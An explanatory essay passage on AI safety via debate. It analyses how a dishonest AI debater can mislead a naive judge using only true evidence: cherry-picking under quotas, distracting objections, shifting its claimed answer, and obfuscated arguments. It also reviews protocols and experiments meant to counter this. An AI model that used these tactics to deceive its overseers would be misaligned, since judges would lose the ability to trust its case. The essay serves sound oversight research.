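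Teja and colleagues identify the starting beliefs under which truthful reporting is stable anyway. They also show that the buyer can always ensure truthful reporting by committing to a suitable decision rule beforehand. In this example, it would be enough to refuse any product that isn't certain to be good. A debate judge can't easily use that rule, because evidence rarely gives certainty and the judge has to pick one of the two answers.

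Kartik and colleagues also consider a case closer to debate. Both parties draw on the same item of evidence, either may fail to find it, and disclosure is free. If their interests are opposed, each discloses strictly less than it would alone. A party alone shows even slightly unfavourable evidence, because silence would look worse. With an opponent, silence is less damaging, since the opponent might be the one hiding something, so the party can leave slightly unfavourable evidence for its opponent to show.

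They conclude that some decision makers would be better off hearing from either party alone than from both. That seems too strong if both parties are equally likely to find the item. Whichever side the item favours will show it if it has found it, so the judge sees favourable and unfavourable items equally often and learns at least as much as from one party. The judge can learn less from a debate when one party is better at finding evidence. Suppose one debater finds an item 90% of the time and its opponent finds it 50% of the time. Alone, the better searcher would show an item slightly unfavourable to itself whenever it found one. In a debate, it leaves that item to its opponent, so the judge sees it 50% of the time instead of 90%.

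## When the judge can take in only a few items

An opponent who has the missing studies can correct the judge only if there is room to show them. Judges have limited time and patience, so a real debate needs an evidence quota, a limit on how many items each side can show. Even when both debaters know everything and neither can lie, a quota can leave the judge undecided or confident of the wrong answer.

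### Debates made up of true facts

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simplified debate that they call feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is a number f, also between 0 and 1, that depends on some of these features. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N.

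Kovařík and Carey leave lying out of their model. The judge can check one feature, so a debater that misreports a feature loses out once its opponent points to the lie. Debaters can therefore mislead the judge only by choosing which features to reveal.

After the debate, the judge's estimate is

f̂ = E[f | revealed features]

The estimate f̂ is the average of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by how probable each world was beforehand. The judge is again naive, in that it calculates f̂ correctly but treats the features as if nobody had chosen them strategically. The debater whose answer is closer to f̂ wins, and its reward is the difference between the two answers' distances from f̂.

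Suppose the question is what share of ten homes saved money, and the judge thinks each home had an even chance of doing so. Eight homes did, so the right answer is 0.8. If each debater can reveal two homes, one side reveals two that saved money and the other reveals the two that didn't. The judge counts each of the remaining six as half a home:

(2 + 0 + 6 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5

Both debaters can predict this. Each debater's reward depends on how close its answer is to the judge's final estimate, so each does best by answering 0.5, even though it knows the truth is 0.8.

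Kovařík and Carey prove that debaters who argue optimally will give the true answer if the question depends on no more than N features. Either debater can then reveal all of these features alone, so neither can keep the judge's estimate away from the truth. With ten homes, letting each debater reveal ten is always enough. But if the question depends on N + 1 features, this guarantee disappears. The error can then be as large as 1, the maximum, and for some questions it is 1/2 on average.

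### Questions that a short debate gets wrong

The worst case comes from what Kovařík and Carey call unfair questions, where one answer takes much more evidence to support than the other. Suppose a medicine counts as safe only if it is safe for each of eleven patient groups, and the judge starts by giving each group an even chance of being safe. The medicine is actually safe for all eleven. If the honest debater has room to present only five groups, six remain unknown, and the judge puts the chance that the medicine is safe at 1 in 64, or 1.6%. With room for ten, the chance rises to 50%, and the judge needs all eleven to be certain. The dishonest debater has no unsafe group to show, but it doesn't need one and can spend its turns on irrelevant facts.

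To make the judge's error as large as possible, Kovařík and Carey let each feature take any value between 0 and 1, and ask whether N + 1 of them are all exactly 1. The judge gives this a probability of zero until it has seen all N + 1.

This happens partly because the judge is naive. A strategic judge would notice that the dishonest side never showed an unsafe group, and would count that in the medicine's favour.

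Other debates are unstable, meaning that the verdict remains uncertain until the end. Suppose a light is off and eleven people walk past the switch, each equally likely to flip it or leave it alone. A judge who knows what ten of them did still has no idea whether the light is on. Debaters who can each describe only ten people do best by answering 0.5, while the truth is either 0 or 1, which gives the average error of 1/2.

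The judge can also be confident and still keep changing sides. Suppose the judge thinks that each person had only a 1% chance of flipping the switch, when in fact all of them did. At first the judge is 90% sure that the light is off. One debater reveals a person who flipped the switch, and the judge becomes 91% sure that it is on. The other debater reveals a second person who also flipped it, and the judge becomes 92% sure that it is off, so whoever spoke last is ahead.

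Kovařík and Carey draw a practical test from this. If a debater's reward changes a lot when the speaking order is reversed, the debate is probably far from the truth.

They also describe distracting evidence, which lets a dishonest debater use up the honest one's turns. In the thermostat debate, the dishonest side might truthfully mention that the energy supplier replaced its meters halfway through the year. This seems to make the billing records useless until the honest debater shows that the supplier corrected the earlier readings. The judge then returns to their original opinion, but each side has used a turn.

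This tactic works better when an objection takes more items to answer than to raise. Suppose each side can show the judge ten items, and each objection takes one item to raise and three to answer. If the dishonest debater raises three objections, it has seven items left for its own case, while the honest debater has only one left after answering them all.

Kovařík and Carey built these questions to make debate fail, so the questions don't show how often it would fail in practice. The researchers do suggest that such behaviour might become the norm with a biased judge.

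### Thirty studies and a quota

Studies of a drug are usually easier to debate than a light switch, because each study is informative by itself. Kovařík and Carey model such cases as independent evidence, meaning that once we know whether the drug works, one study's result doesn't change the probability of another's.

The judge multiplies likelihood ratios as before. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each item adds a fixed amount to the log-odds or subtracts a fixed amount from them. A debater arguing that the drug works wants the sum to be high, so it shows the items that add the most. Its opponent shows the items that subtract the most. After N items each, the result is

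final log-odds = prior log-odds + strongest N items for − strongest N items against

where the strength of an item is the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The order of speaking makes no difference, because nothing one side shows changes the strength of the other side's items.

In the earlier pool of ten favourable and 20 unfavourable studies, each study changes the odds by a factor of 2, which is a strength of 1 in base-2 logarithms. If each side can show five studies, the total strength is 5 − 5 = 0, so the judge is at even odds, or 50%. The result is the same if each side can show ten, because 10 − 10 = 0.

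With a quota of 15, the drug's defender has only ten favourable studies to show. Kovařík and Carey let a debater in this position fill the remaining places with irrelevant items, such as studies of a different drug, which have a ratio of 1. The opponent shows 15 unfavourable studies, and the odds that the drug works fall to 1 to 32. With a quota of 20, the opponent can show all its unfavourable studies, and the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, which matches the evidence in the whole pool.

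Even at a quota of five items, having an opponent helps. The naive judge would otherwise be 97% sure that the drug works, and being unsure is better than being confidently wrong. Raising the quota from five to ten doubles the reading, but the judge stays just as unsure until the opponent presents an eleventh item.

Allowing for selection doesn't help at these quotas either. Suppose a strategic judge knows that the pool holds 30 studies and sees ten on each side. The judge learns only that at least ten are favourable and at least ten unfavourable, which is equally probable whether or not the drug works. With a quota of eleven, the defender has to show an irrelevant study. The naive judge only moves to 2 to 1 against the drug, but the strategic judge can tell that the defender has run out of favourable studies and moves to 1,024 to 1 against, the same odds as in consultancy.

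A ban on irrelevant items would have a similar effect at a quota of 15. The defender would have to fill its last five places with unfavourable studies, and the judge would see the whole pool.

### Five strong items against twenty weak ones

All the studies so far were equally strong. Now suppose the drug is still useless, but the pool contains five items in its favour with a likelihood ratio of 4 and 20 items against it that each favour the true answer by 2 to 1. The total hasn't changed:

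4⁵ × (1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,024

With a quota of five, however, the judge sees

4⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 32

or odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the drug. Both sides have shown their best evidence, every item is authentic, and the judge has weighed each one correctly.

| Items each side can show | Ten items for and 20 against, all equally strong | Five strong items for and 20 weaker ones against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even (50%) | 2 to 1 for the drug (67%) |
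| 5 | Even (50%) | 32 to 1 for the drug (97%) |
| 10 | Even (50%) | Even (50%) |
| 15 | 32 to 1 against (3%) | 32 to 1 against (3%) |
| 20 | 1,024 to 1 against (0.1%) | 1,024 to 1 against (0.1%) |

A quota favors the side with the strongest few items, even if the other side's evidence has more total weight. In the second pool, lengthening the debate from one item per side to five raises the judge's confidence in the false answer from 67% to 97%. The true answer doesn't take the lead until each side can show eleven items.

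A false answer can plausibly have a few strong items. Even when the drug doesn't work, an item with a ratio of 4 will occasionally turn up, and a large literature gives it many chances to do so.

Testing the debate by reversing the order would not reveal this error. Order makes no difference when the evidence is independent, so the debate looks stable even though the judge is 97% sure of the wrong answer.

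Kovařík and Carey offer another check, which works if the debaters show their strongest items first. No unseen item can then be stronger than the last one its side showed. At a quota of five, the last item shown against the drug has a ratio of 2. A judge who knows that the pool holds 25 items knows that 15 remain. If all 15 count against the drug at that ratio, the odds fall from 32 to 1 in favour to 1,024 to 1 against, as would happen here. The judge can't be sure of that, but can see that the verdict isn't safe. This check isn't available with open-world evidence, because the judge doesn't know how many items remain.

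*AI safety via debate* notes that debates can be short partly because a debater only has to refute one of its opponent's arguments, but that this works less well when a strong case combines many weak pieces of evidence. The paper suggests requiring debaters to state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. This would protect the 20 weaker items from unfair attacks, but the judge still couldn't take them all in.

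A quota does much less harm when a few features largely determine the answer. Kovařík and Carey show this for questions where each feature's maximum effect on the answer is half that of the feature before it. Here, each argument halves the range of possible values for one feature. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. If L is 1, the error is at most 1/8 after nine rounds and at most 1/32 after 25.

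### Getting more out of two arguments

The judge in a feature debate takes each item at face value. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) show that a listener with very little time can do better by interpreting arguments less literally. In their example, five equally important facts each favour one of two answers, and the right answer is the one most of them favour. The debaters know all five facts and can't lie, but the listener can hear only two arguments.

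There are 32 possible combinations of facts. If each side makes one argument and the listener simply weighs them, the result is a tie unless all five facts favour the same side. In the other 30 combinations, the listener has to toss a coin, which leads to 15 mistakes on average.

The listener can cut this to four by hearing only one debater and insisting on certain pairs of facts. If the facts are numbered 1 to 5, the debater wins by showing any two of facts 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5. Any three facts include an accepted pair, so a debater with the right answer always wins. A debater with the wrong answer has at most two facts on its side, and it wins only if they form one of the four accepted pairs.

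Under the best rule, one debater speaks first and the listener accepts only certain facts as a reply. For example, if the first debater cites fact 1, the second can win only by citing fact 2. Fact 3 is just as important, but it doesn't count as a reply to fact 1. This rule leads to three mistakes. If both debaters must speak at the same time, even the best rule leads to five.

People may already judge replies somewhat like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine an argument about which of two TV channels was better. Their opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could reply with an equally good report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply.

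These rules depend on a complete list of facts that the listener can number in advance. Nobody has such a list for open-world evidence, so a judge couldn't work out which replies to accept.

Another way to save the judge's time is to let debaters make claims about more evidence than they show, such as how many of the 30 studies were unfavourable. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study debates in which one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other either accepts it or points to a mistake. For a calculation of about a million simple logical steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed step and three are enough to check it. Kovařík and Carey think that claims about evidence that isn't shown may be critical to the success of debate, but feature debate doesn't allow them.

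### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues ran an experiment in 2018 that is very close to a feature debate. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of small images of white handwritten digits on a black background. The judge is an AI model that decides which digit an image shows. Two debaters see the whole image, and each names a different digit, one of which is correct. They then take turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time, until the judge has seen four or six in total. The debater whose digit the judge scores higher wins.

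The debaters can choose pixels but can't fake them. OpenAI says the image stands for information beyond human scale, and each pixel for one point in a discussion.

Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand on pixels picked at random and then left it unchanged, so it had no experience of pixels chosen to mislead it. The debaters had a large advantage because, before each move, they used a search method that tried 10,000 possible continuations and checked how the judge would respond.

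As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the judge recognised the digit from random pixels. For the debates, they counted an image as a success only if the honest debater could beat all nine possible false digits, each in a separate game:

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar names its digit first | Debate, liar can change its digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
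| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

When the liar had to name its digit first, four pixels chosen by two opposing debaters gave the naive judge much better evidence than six pixels chosen at random.

In the harder version, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. The honest debater therefore couldn't pick pixels to rule out one particular lie. In a debate about a drug, the dishonest side could similarly gain by shifting from "it cures the disease" to "it relieves the symptoms" as the evidence came in.

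Reversing the order of the debaters also changed the results. With six pixels and a liar committed to one digit, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it went second and 87.4% when it went first. When the liar could change its digit, these rates fell to 81.5% and 67.4%, and the gap grew from 3 to 14 percentage points.

### Why digits may be kinder than a literature

A judge can learn a lot about a digit from a few pixels. A white pixel in the middle of the image, for example, makes a 0 very unlikely. A single study is rarely as informative about a medical or political question, where the true answer may depend on many weak results, like the 20 weaker items above.

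The judge also sees the revealed pixels as one picture, without any words around them, so a debater can't describe a pixel misleadingly or make it seem more important by putting it first. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls the experiment promising, but asks whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The experiment can't settle that question, because its judge sees only pixels.

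Even with digits, some true answers were hard to defend. With six pixels, the successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the debaters couldn't reveal black pixels. Most of the white parts of a 5 could also belong to an 8, so the honest debater would have to show a black spot where an 8 would be white. In a research literature, the equivalent of that black spot is a null result, which researchers may never have published.

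The random-pixel baseline is also less demanding than a comparison with a single, unopposed debater. A variant in *my personal research agenda version 1*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, adds that comparison. The judge sees a few small squares of each image, and a single debater can choose any digit and the squares that best support it. With the single debater, the judge reached about 90% of the accuracy of a classifier that sees the whole image, and adding an opponent raised that to about 95%. The opponent's contribution looks much smaller here than in the 2018 results. But the single debater was free to argue for the true digit, which was usually also the easiest to support, so we can't tell how often it would have succeeded if it had been assigned a false one.

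A judge might do better after training against misleading selections. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) train a judge called Arthur with two other players, who show Arthur real parts of an image. Merlin chooses parts to lead Arthur to the right class, and Morgana chooses parts to lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told who chose the parts and can answer "Don't know". The researchers use how often Arthur succeeds with Merlin and how often Morgana fools Arthur to calculate a minimum for how reliably Merlin's selections indicate the right class.

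Unlike the quota calculations, this guarantee doesn't assume that the features are independent, but it does depend on how strongly they are correlated and on Morgana being roughly as good as Merlin at finding persuasive features. In tests on pairs of digits, the guarantee became much weaker when Arthur saw very few pixels. One reason was that he tended to give up on one of the two digits, which a debate judge who has to pick a winner can't do.

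This kind of training needs images whose correct labels are already known. Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed for that reason, since debate is supposed to work even when the right answer is unknown. Labelled digits are plentiful, but a judge for an open scientific question would have to practise on questions researchers have already settled, in the hope that misleading selections look similar in both.

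## Why a case with no false statement is hard to refute

Normally, an honest debater only has to find something false in the other side's case and narrow the debate to a claim small enough for the judge to test. This doesn't require a judge who can recognise a misleading selection.

In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues turned this idea into detailed rules after running debates between people about physics puzzles. Each debater supports its answer with a few claims and objects to claims made by the other side. The next round covers only one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

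In the earlier example, a drug has 10 favourable and 20 unfavourable studies, and the dishonest debater cites five of the favourable ones. Under these rules, the honest debater can dispute any of the five, but the judge will look it up and find that the dishonest debater described it correctly. The dishonest debater therefore wins if the debate narrows to one of these claims. The only false step in the argument is the unstated assumption that the five studies are a fair sample of the research.

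In debates run by Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest side often broke a question down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Their rules therefore let a debater object to the structure of an argument as well as to its claims. *Debate update*, a December 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, added a "meta-debate" question to each round about which answer is better, given everything both sides said in that round. The honest debater can move the debate to that question and argue that the claims, though true, don't support the dishonest side's answer.

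This gives the honest debater something to object to, but the debater still has to show the judge that the five studies are unrepresentative. How hard that is depends on whether one missing fact would reverse the verdict or the contrary evidence is spread over many facts.

### When one missing fact is enough

Suppose the dishonest debater also left out a very large trial that found no effect and that favours the true answer by 100 to 1. The five favourable studies have brought a naive judge to 32 to 1 in favour of the drug. Once the honest debater shows the trial, the odds become about 3 to 1 against the drug. An omitted item reverses a naive judge's verdict if its likelihood ratio exceeds the odds that the other items have built up. A strategic judge, who gave the five studies almost no weight, would need much less persuading.

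The dishonest debater might reply that patients in the large trial took only half the usual dose. This claim is about one document, so the honest debater can deny it and the judge can look up the dose. The debate has narrowed to a single fact, as it did with the passport that wouldn't arrive in time.

Retractions and failed replications aren't always decisive. If a journal has retracted one of the five studies, the other four still give odds of 16 to 1 in favour. The odds are the same if a failed replication only cancels out the study it repeated. A retraction is decisive only when the rest of the case depends on what was withdrawn, for example when all five studies analysed the same patients and the hospital has since withdrawn the data.

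### When the contrary evidence is spread out

Without the large trial, the honest debater has only the 20 unfavourable studies, each of which halves the odds. It shows one, and the odds fall from 32:1 to 16:1. The dishonest debater then shows a sixth favourable study, without disputing the unfavourable one, and the odds return to 32:1.

The debate can't be narrowed to a single disputed study, because the two sides agree about every study either has mentioned and disagree only about what all 30 show together. The dishonest debater can also dismiss each unfavourable study by saying, truthfully, that it is just one among many. Letting the last round decide would make things worse, because a round about a single study shows very little about the other 29.

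The honest debater would win if it could show all 20 studies, but an evidence quota may prevent that. It then needs a way to make the judge consider many studies at once.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate researchers have studied a similar difficulty called obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano use the term for a large argument with a few wrong steps that neither debater can feasibly find, although both know the conclusion is false.

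A simple example is RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of smaller primes nobody has found. The honest debater claims that the number has prime factors, because a quick test shows that it isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which, because anyone who could reliably tell whether there was a factor below a given number could use that ability to find the factors.

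The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that some step must be wrong but that it doesn't know which. The judge then hears two long arguments and two vague objections, and any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could probably explain that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. They worried more about arguments that people had constructed in their experiments, about floating icebergs and balls on strings. These looked much like honest arguments, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied.

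They also describe a way to defend a false claim F. The debater picks another claim A that has an even chance of being true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, it can't imply F, and if A is false, the first claim is false. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, which gives four claims with one false among them, then eight. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 claims is false. An honest debater who has to guess will find it about once in a thousand debates.

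Honest arguments can have the same problem, because an expert's reasons are often hard to break into steps that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest physics arguments in which the largest disagreement over any of the smallest claims was between about 100% and 96% confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

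They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument must be short enough for those checks to work, or robust, meaning that it can fail only if many of its steps are wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI can't always write out the whole argument, because the version a person could judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

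### How far cherry-picking resembles this

Cherry-picking and obfuscation both give the opponent no false step to point to. A judge who checks one of the 1,024 claims will nearly always find it true, and a judge who checks one of the five studies always will. The honest debater can only object to the argument as a whole, and a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a sound argument.

The RSA-2048 and drug examples differ in what the honest debater knows. With RSA-2048, it can't find the false claim however long it looks. With the drug, an honest debater who has read all 30 studies can name the 20 that are missing, but struggles to convey them to the judge. More computing power wouldn't help the debater much, but giving the judge more time to read would.

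Someone who checked all 1,024 claims would find the false one, but checking all five cited studies would reveal nothing wrong, because the contrary evidence is outside the dishonest case. A judge with access to the full pool of studies could easily test the claim that most of them favour the drug by checking some at random, since two out of three are unfavourable.

An honest debater can also face both problems at once. An AI model may have learned from its training data that drugs of this kind rarely work, without being able to cite the trials. It can then detect that the dishonest case leaves something out but can't identify what. Barnes and Christiano mention a similar difficulty, in which the honest side has a correct intuition based on many examples but can't convey it to a judge.

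### Claiming a total and halving it

When the honest debater knows what is missing, it can say so in one sentence: "Of the 30 studies, 20 are unfavourable." The dishonest debater must then accept or deny that count. If it accepts, the judge can take all 30 studies into account after hearing a single claim.

If it denies the total, the debaters can halve the list, as in the prime-counting example from *AI safety via debate*. They number the studies from 1 to 30, and the dishonest debater claims that 20 are favourable, when only 10 are. It must then divide its total between the two halves, and the honest debater picks a half whose figure is too high. They repeat this until one study is left:

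| Studies in dispute | Favourable, according to the dishonest debater | Actually favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 to 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 to 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The judge has to check that each pair of figures adds up and then read study 2, which is unfavourable. The false total has led to a false statement about a particular document, and the original case contained no such statement.

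If the list of studies is short, the dishonest debater could instead mark each one as favourable or unfavourable and let the honest debater point to a wrong entry, as in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove there that a judge can't read much less than this method requires. If every item could affect the answer, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits for n items, or at least five bits for 30 studies. Checking places at random and accepting an error rate of up to a third can save only about three bits in the worst case.

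These results assume that the evidence is a fixed string of bits, that the judge can look up any bit, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

### Which studies count, and what counts as favourable

Halving works for prime numbers because everyone agrees which numbers are on the list and what makes a number prime. There is no such agreement about which studies from the open web belong on a list or how to classify each one.

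The more obvious problem is which studies to list. Suppose the dishonest debater finds 15 small unpublished trials on the manufacturer's website, all of them favourable. It can say that 25 of 45 studies favour the drug, while the honest debater says 10 of 30. Both totals are correct for their own lists. If the debaters keep halving the disagreement to find its source, they will end up at study 31, which is real and favourable. The judge then has to decide whether an unpublished trial by the manufacturer belongs on the list, and reading the trial won't settle that.

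Even if the debaters agree on the list of studies, they may disagree about how to classify one. For example, six of the 20 unfavourable studies might have found an improvement in the first week that had disappeared by the twelfth. A debater who counts any improvement as favourable gets 16 out of 30, a majority. Halving would lead the judge to one of these six studies, but reading it would only confirm what both sides had said, that there was an early improvement and it didn't last.

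Barnes and colleagues show that even counting primes can go wrong like this. In their example, the dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the numbers up to 10, and then to a claim that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the claim is true, but 5 may already have been counted in the lower range. If it excludes 5, the claim is false, because 7 is the only prime left.

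Their remedy is cross-examination, in which the honest debater can question a copy of its opponent as it was when it made the claim. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its definition to fit what came later. When asked what "between" means, it has to commit to one definition, and the honest debater then knows which step to attack. The same question about "favourable" would stop a debater from using one definition in the total and another when challenged. But the judge still wouldn't know whether the first week or the twelfth matters more.

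Studies also differ in strength, so a simple count can mislead. The debaters could instead make claims about the combined likelihood ratio of all 30 studies, but the dishonest side could then spread its error across the studies again. If it overstates the case for the drug by a factor of only 1.3 in every study, the combined odds change from 1,024 to 1 against the drug to about 2.6 to 1 in favour. When the debaters reach a single study, one says that it favours the drug by 2 to 1 and the other says 2.6 to 1, and few judges could tell which is right.

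Halving can also fail if the honest debater doesn't know the subtotals. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters who know the correct total for a long list but can count only short stretches of it exactly and must estimate the rest. To apply their example to a literature, suppose there are 32,768 papers and each debater can check 32. The dishonest debater adds 100 to the true number of favourable papers and spreads the excess evenly. After one halving, its figure for each half is about 50 too high. If the honest debater's estimates are too rough to show this, it has to guess which half to pursue. After ten halvings, 32 papers are left and the expected excess is about 0.1, so the dishonest debater's figure for them is probably correct.

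This is an obfuscated argument that takes the form of a count. An honest debater can respond to cherry-picking by claiming a total, which works best when that debater has read all the evidence and only the judge hasn't.

### Letting one side estimate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules for debates in which nobody can locate the flaw. Instead of looking for the false step, one debater only has to say how likely each step is to be true. The two sides have different jobs, which for a yes-or-no question work as follows:

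1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward to the extent that this probability agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the question into subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
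4. A fixed rule works out what these probabilities imply for the question. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains. If it differs in the opposite direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim, with higher stakes.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the prover gains or loses depending on how that judgment compares with the estimator's probability.

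The prover gains whatever the estimator loses, and this scoring deals with obfuscation. Suppose a false conclusion depends on ten subclaims all being true, but one is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can reject the conclusion while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, because it holds that exactly one is false. If the prover picks a subclaim and argues that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing. It could gain only if it knew which subclaim was false. A dishonest prover therefore can't benefit from a flaw that neither side can find, whereas in ordinary debate the honest side would lose.

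The same estimates cause trouble when all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest estimator can still give each of them 90% and reject the conclusion. Each probability is only slightly wrong, so an honest prover has little to gain by exposing it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the argument to be stable. If each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, they require that

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

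where a low ρ (rho) means a stable argument. In the example, ρ is 10, because doubting each subclaim by 10% is enough to overturn the conclusion completely.

They illustrate stability with a count of studies. If 20 out of 30 studies support a drug, five of the 20 would have to be wrong before the majority disappears. If those five are picked at random, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of changing, but the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If only 16 out of 30 support the drug, one wrong study removes the majority, and ρ rises to 16. A conclusion that rests on many pieces of evidence can therefore be fairly stable, unlike a mathematical proof that fails if any step fails.

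### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem has two parts. An honest prover that can break the question down in a stable way, and can answer all the subclaims, earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, where d is the depth of the breakdown. For any prover, honest or not, there is also an estimator with comparable computing power that limits the prover's average payoff to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + a small margin

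When stable breakdowns are available, the prover does best by answering correctly. With ρ at 4 and a depth of 3, the honest prover is guaranteed at least 1/256 of a point. With ρ at 16, the guarantee falls to 1/65,536, which would make the reward for honesty much harder to detect in training.

The limit on a dishonest prover doesn't depend on stability. If a true answer has no stable breakdown, the protocol rejects it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety.

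An earlier preprint of the theorem defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main result, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in the July 2026 version. The theorem shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Their procedure for constructing it "cannot be run", because each step needs the true answers. They suggest training the estimator several times for every update to the prover, but whether this would work with language models is an open question.

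The estimator's size also grows very quickly with q, the number of subclaims in a round. Its formula contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 32,768 for five subclaims and about 10²⁷ for 30. A debater with 30 studies therefore couldn't make each one a subclaim. It would have to group them and make claims about each group, which again requires an agreed list.

### Whether this reaches cherry-picked evidence

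In the drug example, the protocol tests whether a conclusion about the literature would survive if some of the studies turned out to be flawed. It assumes that everyone knows which studies are in the literature. Selective citation is a different risk, though the example makes the protocol look well suited to it.

A prover arguing for the useless drug might offer the five favourable studies as five subclaims. All five are true, so an honest estimator has to give each a probability close to 100%. If five favourable studies are enough under the fixed rule, the conclusion follows and the estimator loses. The theorem assumes that this rule is correct, but the rule fails when the evidence is cherry-picked.

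The protocol could help if the prover also had to defend the subclaim that the five studies are typical. The estimator could give this a low probability without finding a missing study, and the prover would then have to support it with further subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a similar requirement for software, where a prover that has written some code must supply enough tests to show that it probably works, even if the estimator can't find a bug. A programmer could cherry-pick tests too, but the code shows which functions the tests leave out, and nobody has a comparable list for a scientific literature.

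So someone would eventually have to judge directly whether the five studies are typical. A naive judge would say yes, and the estimator would lose points even though its doubt was justified. The guarantee depends on that judgment being right, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic human error as a problem for future protocols to address.

Another drawback is that the estimator only gives probabilities and doesn't present evidence. Even if it can identify exactly which 20 studies are missing, it can't show them to anyone. In ordinary debate, the honest side can use that information, which is its main advantage over a debater facing an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the exchange of arguments and counterarguments in the original proposal, and hope that later work will combine the two. For cherry-picking, a natural combination would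 let the estimator name a missing source whenever it gives a low probability.

An honest prover can't prove that no other studies exist, so the estimator can keep rating the prover's five studies as unlikely to be typical, even when they are the only ones. The protocol would then reject a true answer. That may be acceptable where a false answer would do much more harm, but it would probably happen often with open-world evidence.

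Developers could notice the problem if the judges were reliable, because the prover's average payoff would stay below the level the theorem guarantees for honest play. With naive judges, a prover could reach that level by presenting cherry-picked studies, and training would appear to have succeeded.

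## What experiments with AI debate show about omitted evidence

Only experiments can show how often real judges overlook what a debater leaves out. Most early experiments used a story that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. A dishonest debater could leave out any part of the story, but its opponent had the same text. Later experiments used claims about the real world, for which nobody has a complete list of the evidence.

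### Debates about a hidden story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported the first results in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (2022). In a follow-up the same year, they found that two turns didn't help either.

Michael and colleagues had more success with questions from the same collection, known as QuALITY. Their debates lasted as many rounds as the judge wanted, and most of the debaters and judges were students from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The best achievable score was probably about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

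The judges in consultancies did worse even though they saw more of the story. A consultancy revealed 5.8% of it on average, or about 1,600 characters, while a debate revealed 3.5%, or about 970. The extra quotations, though genuine, didn't make up for having a single person choose them all.

Judges were right about 60% of the time when a consultant defended the wrong answer and, assuming exactly half of the consultants were dishonest, 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. With debate, they were right 84% of the time, which is much better than with a dishonest consultant and only slightly worse than with an honest one. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the debates began in February 2023 and the researchers added consultancy in June, by which time some participants had changed.

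### Who left out the evidence

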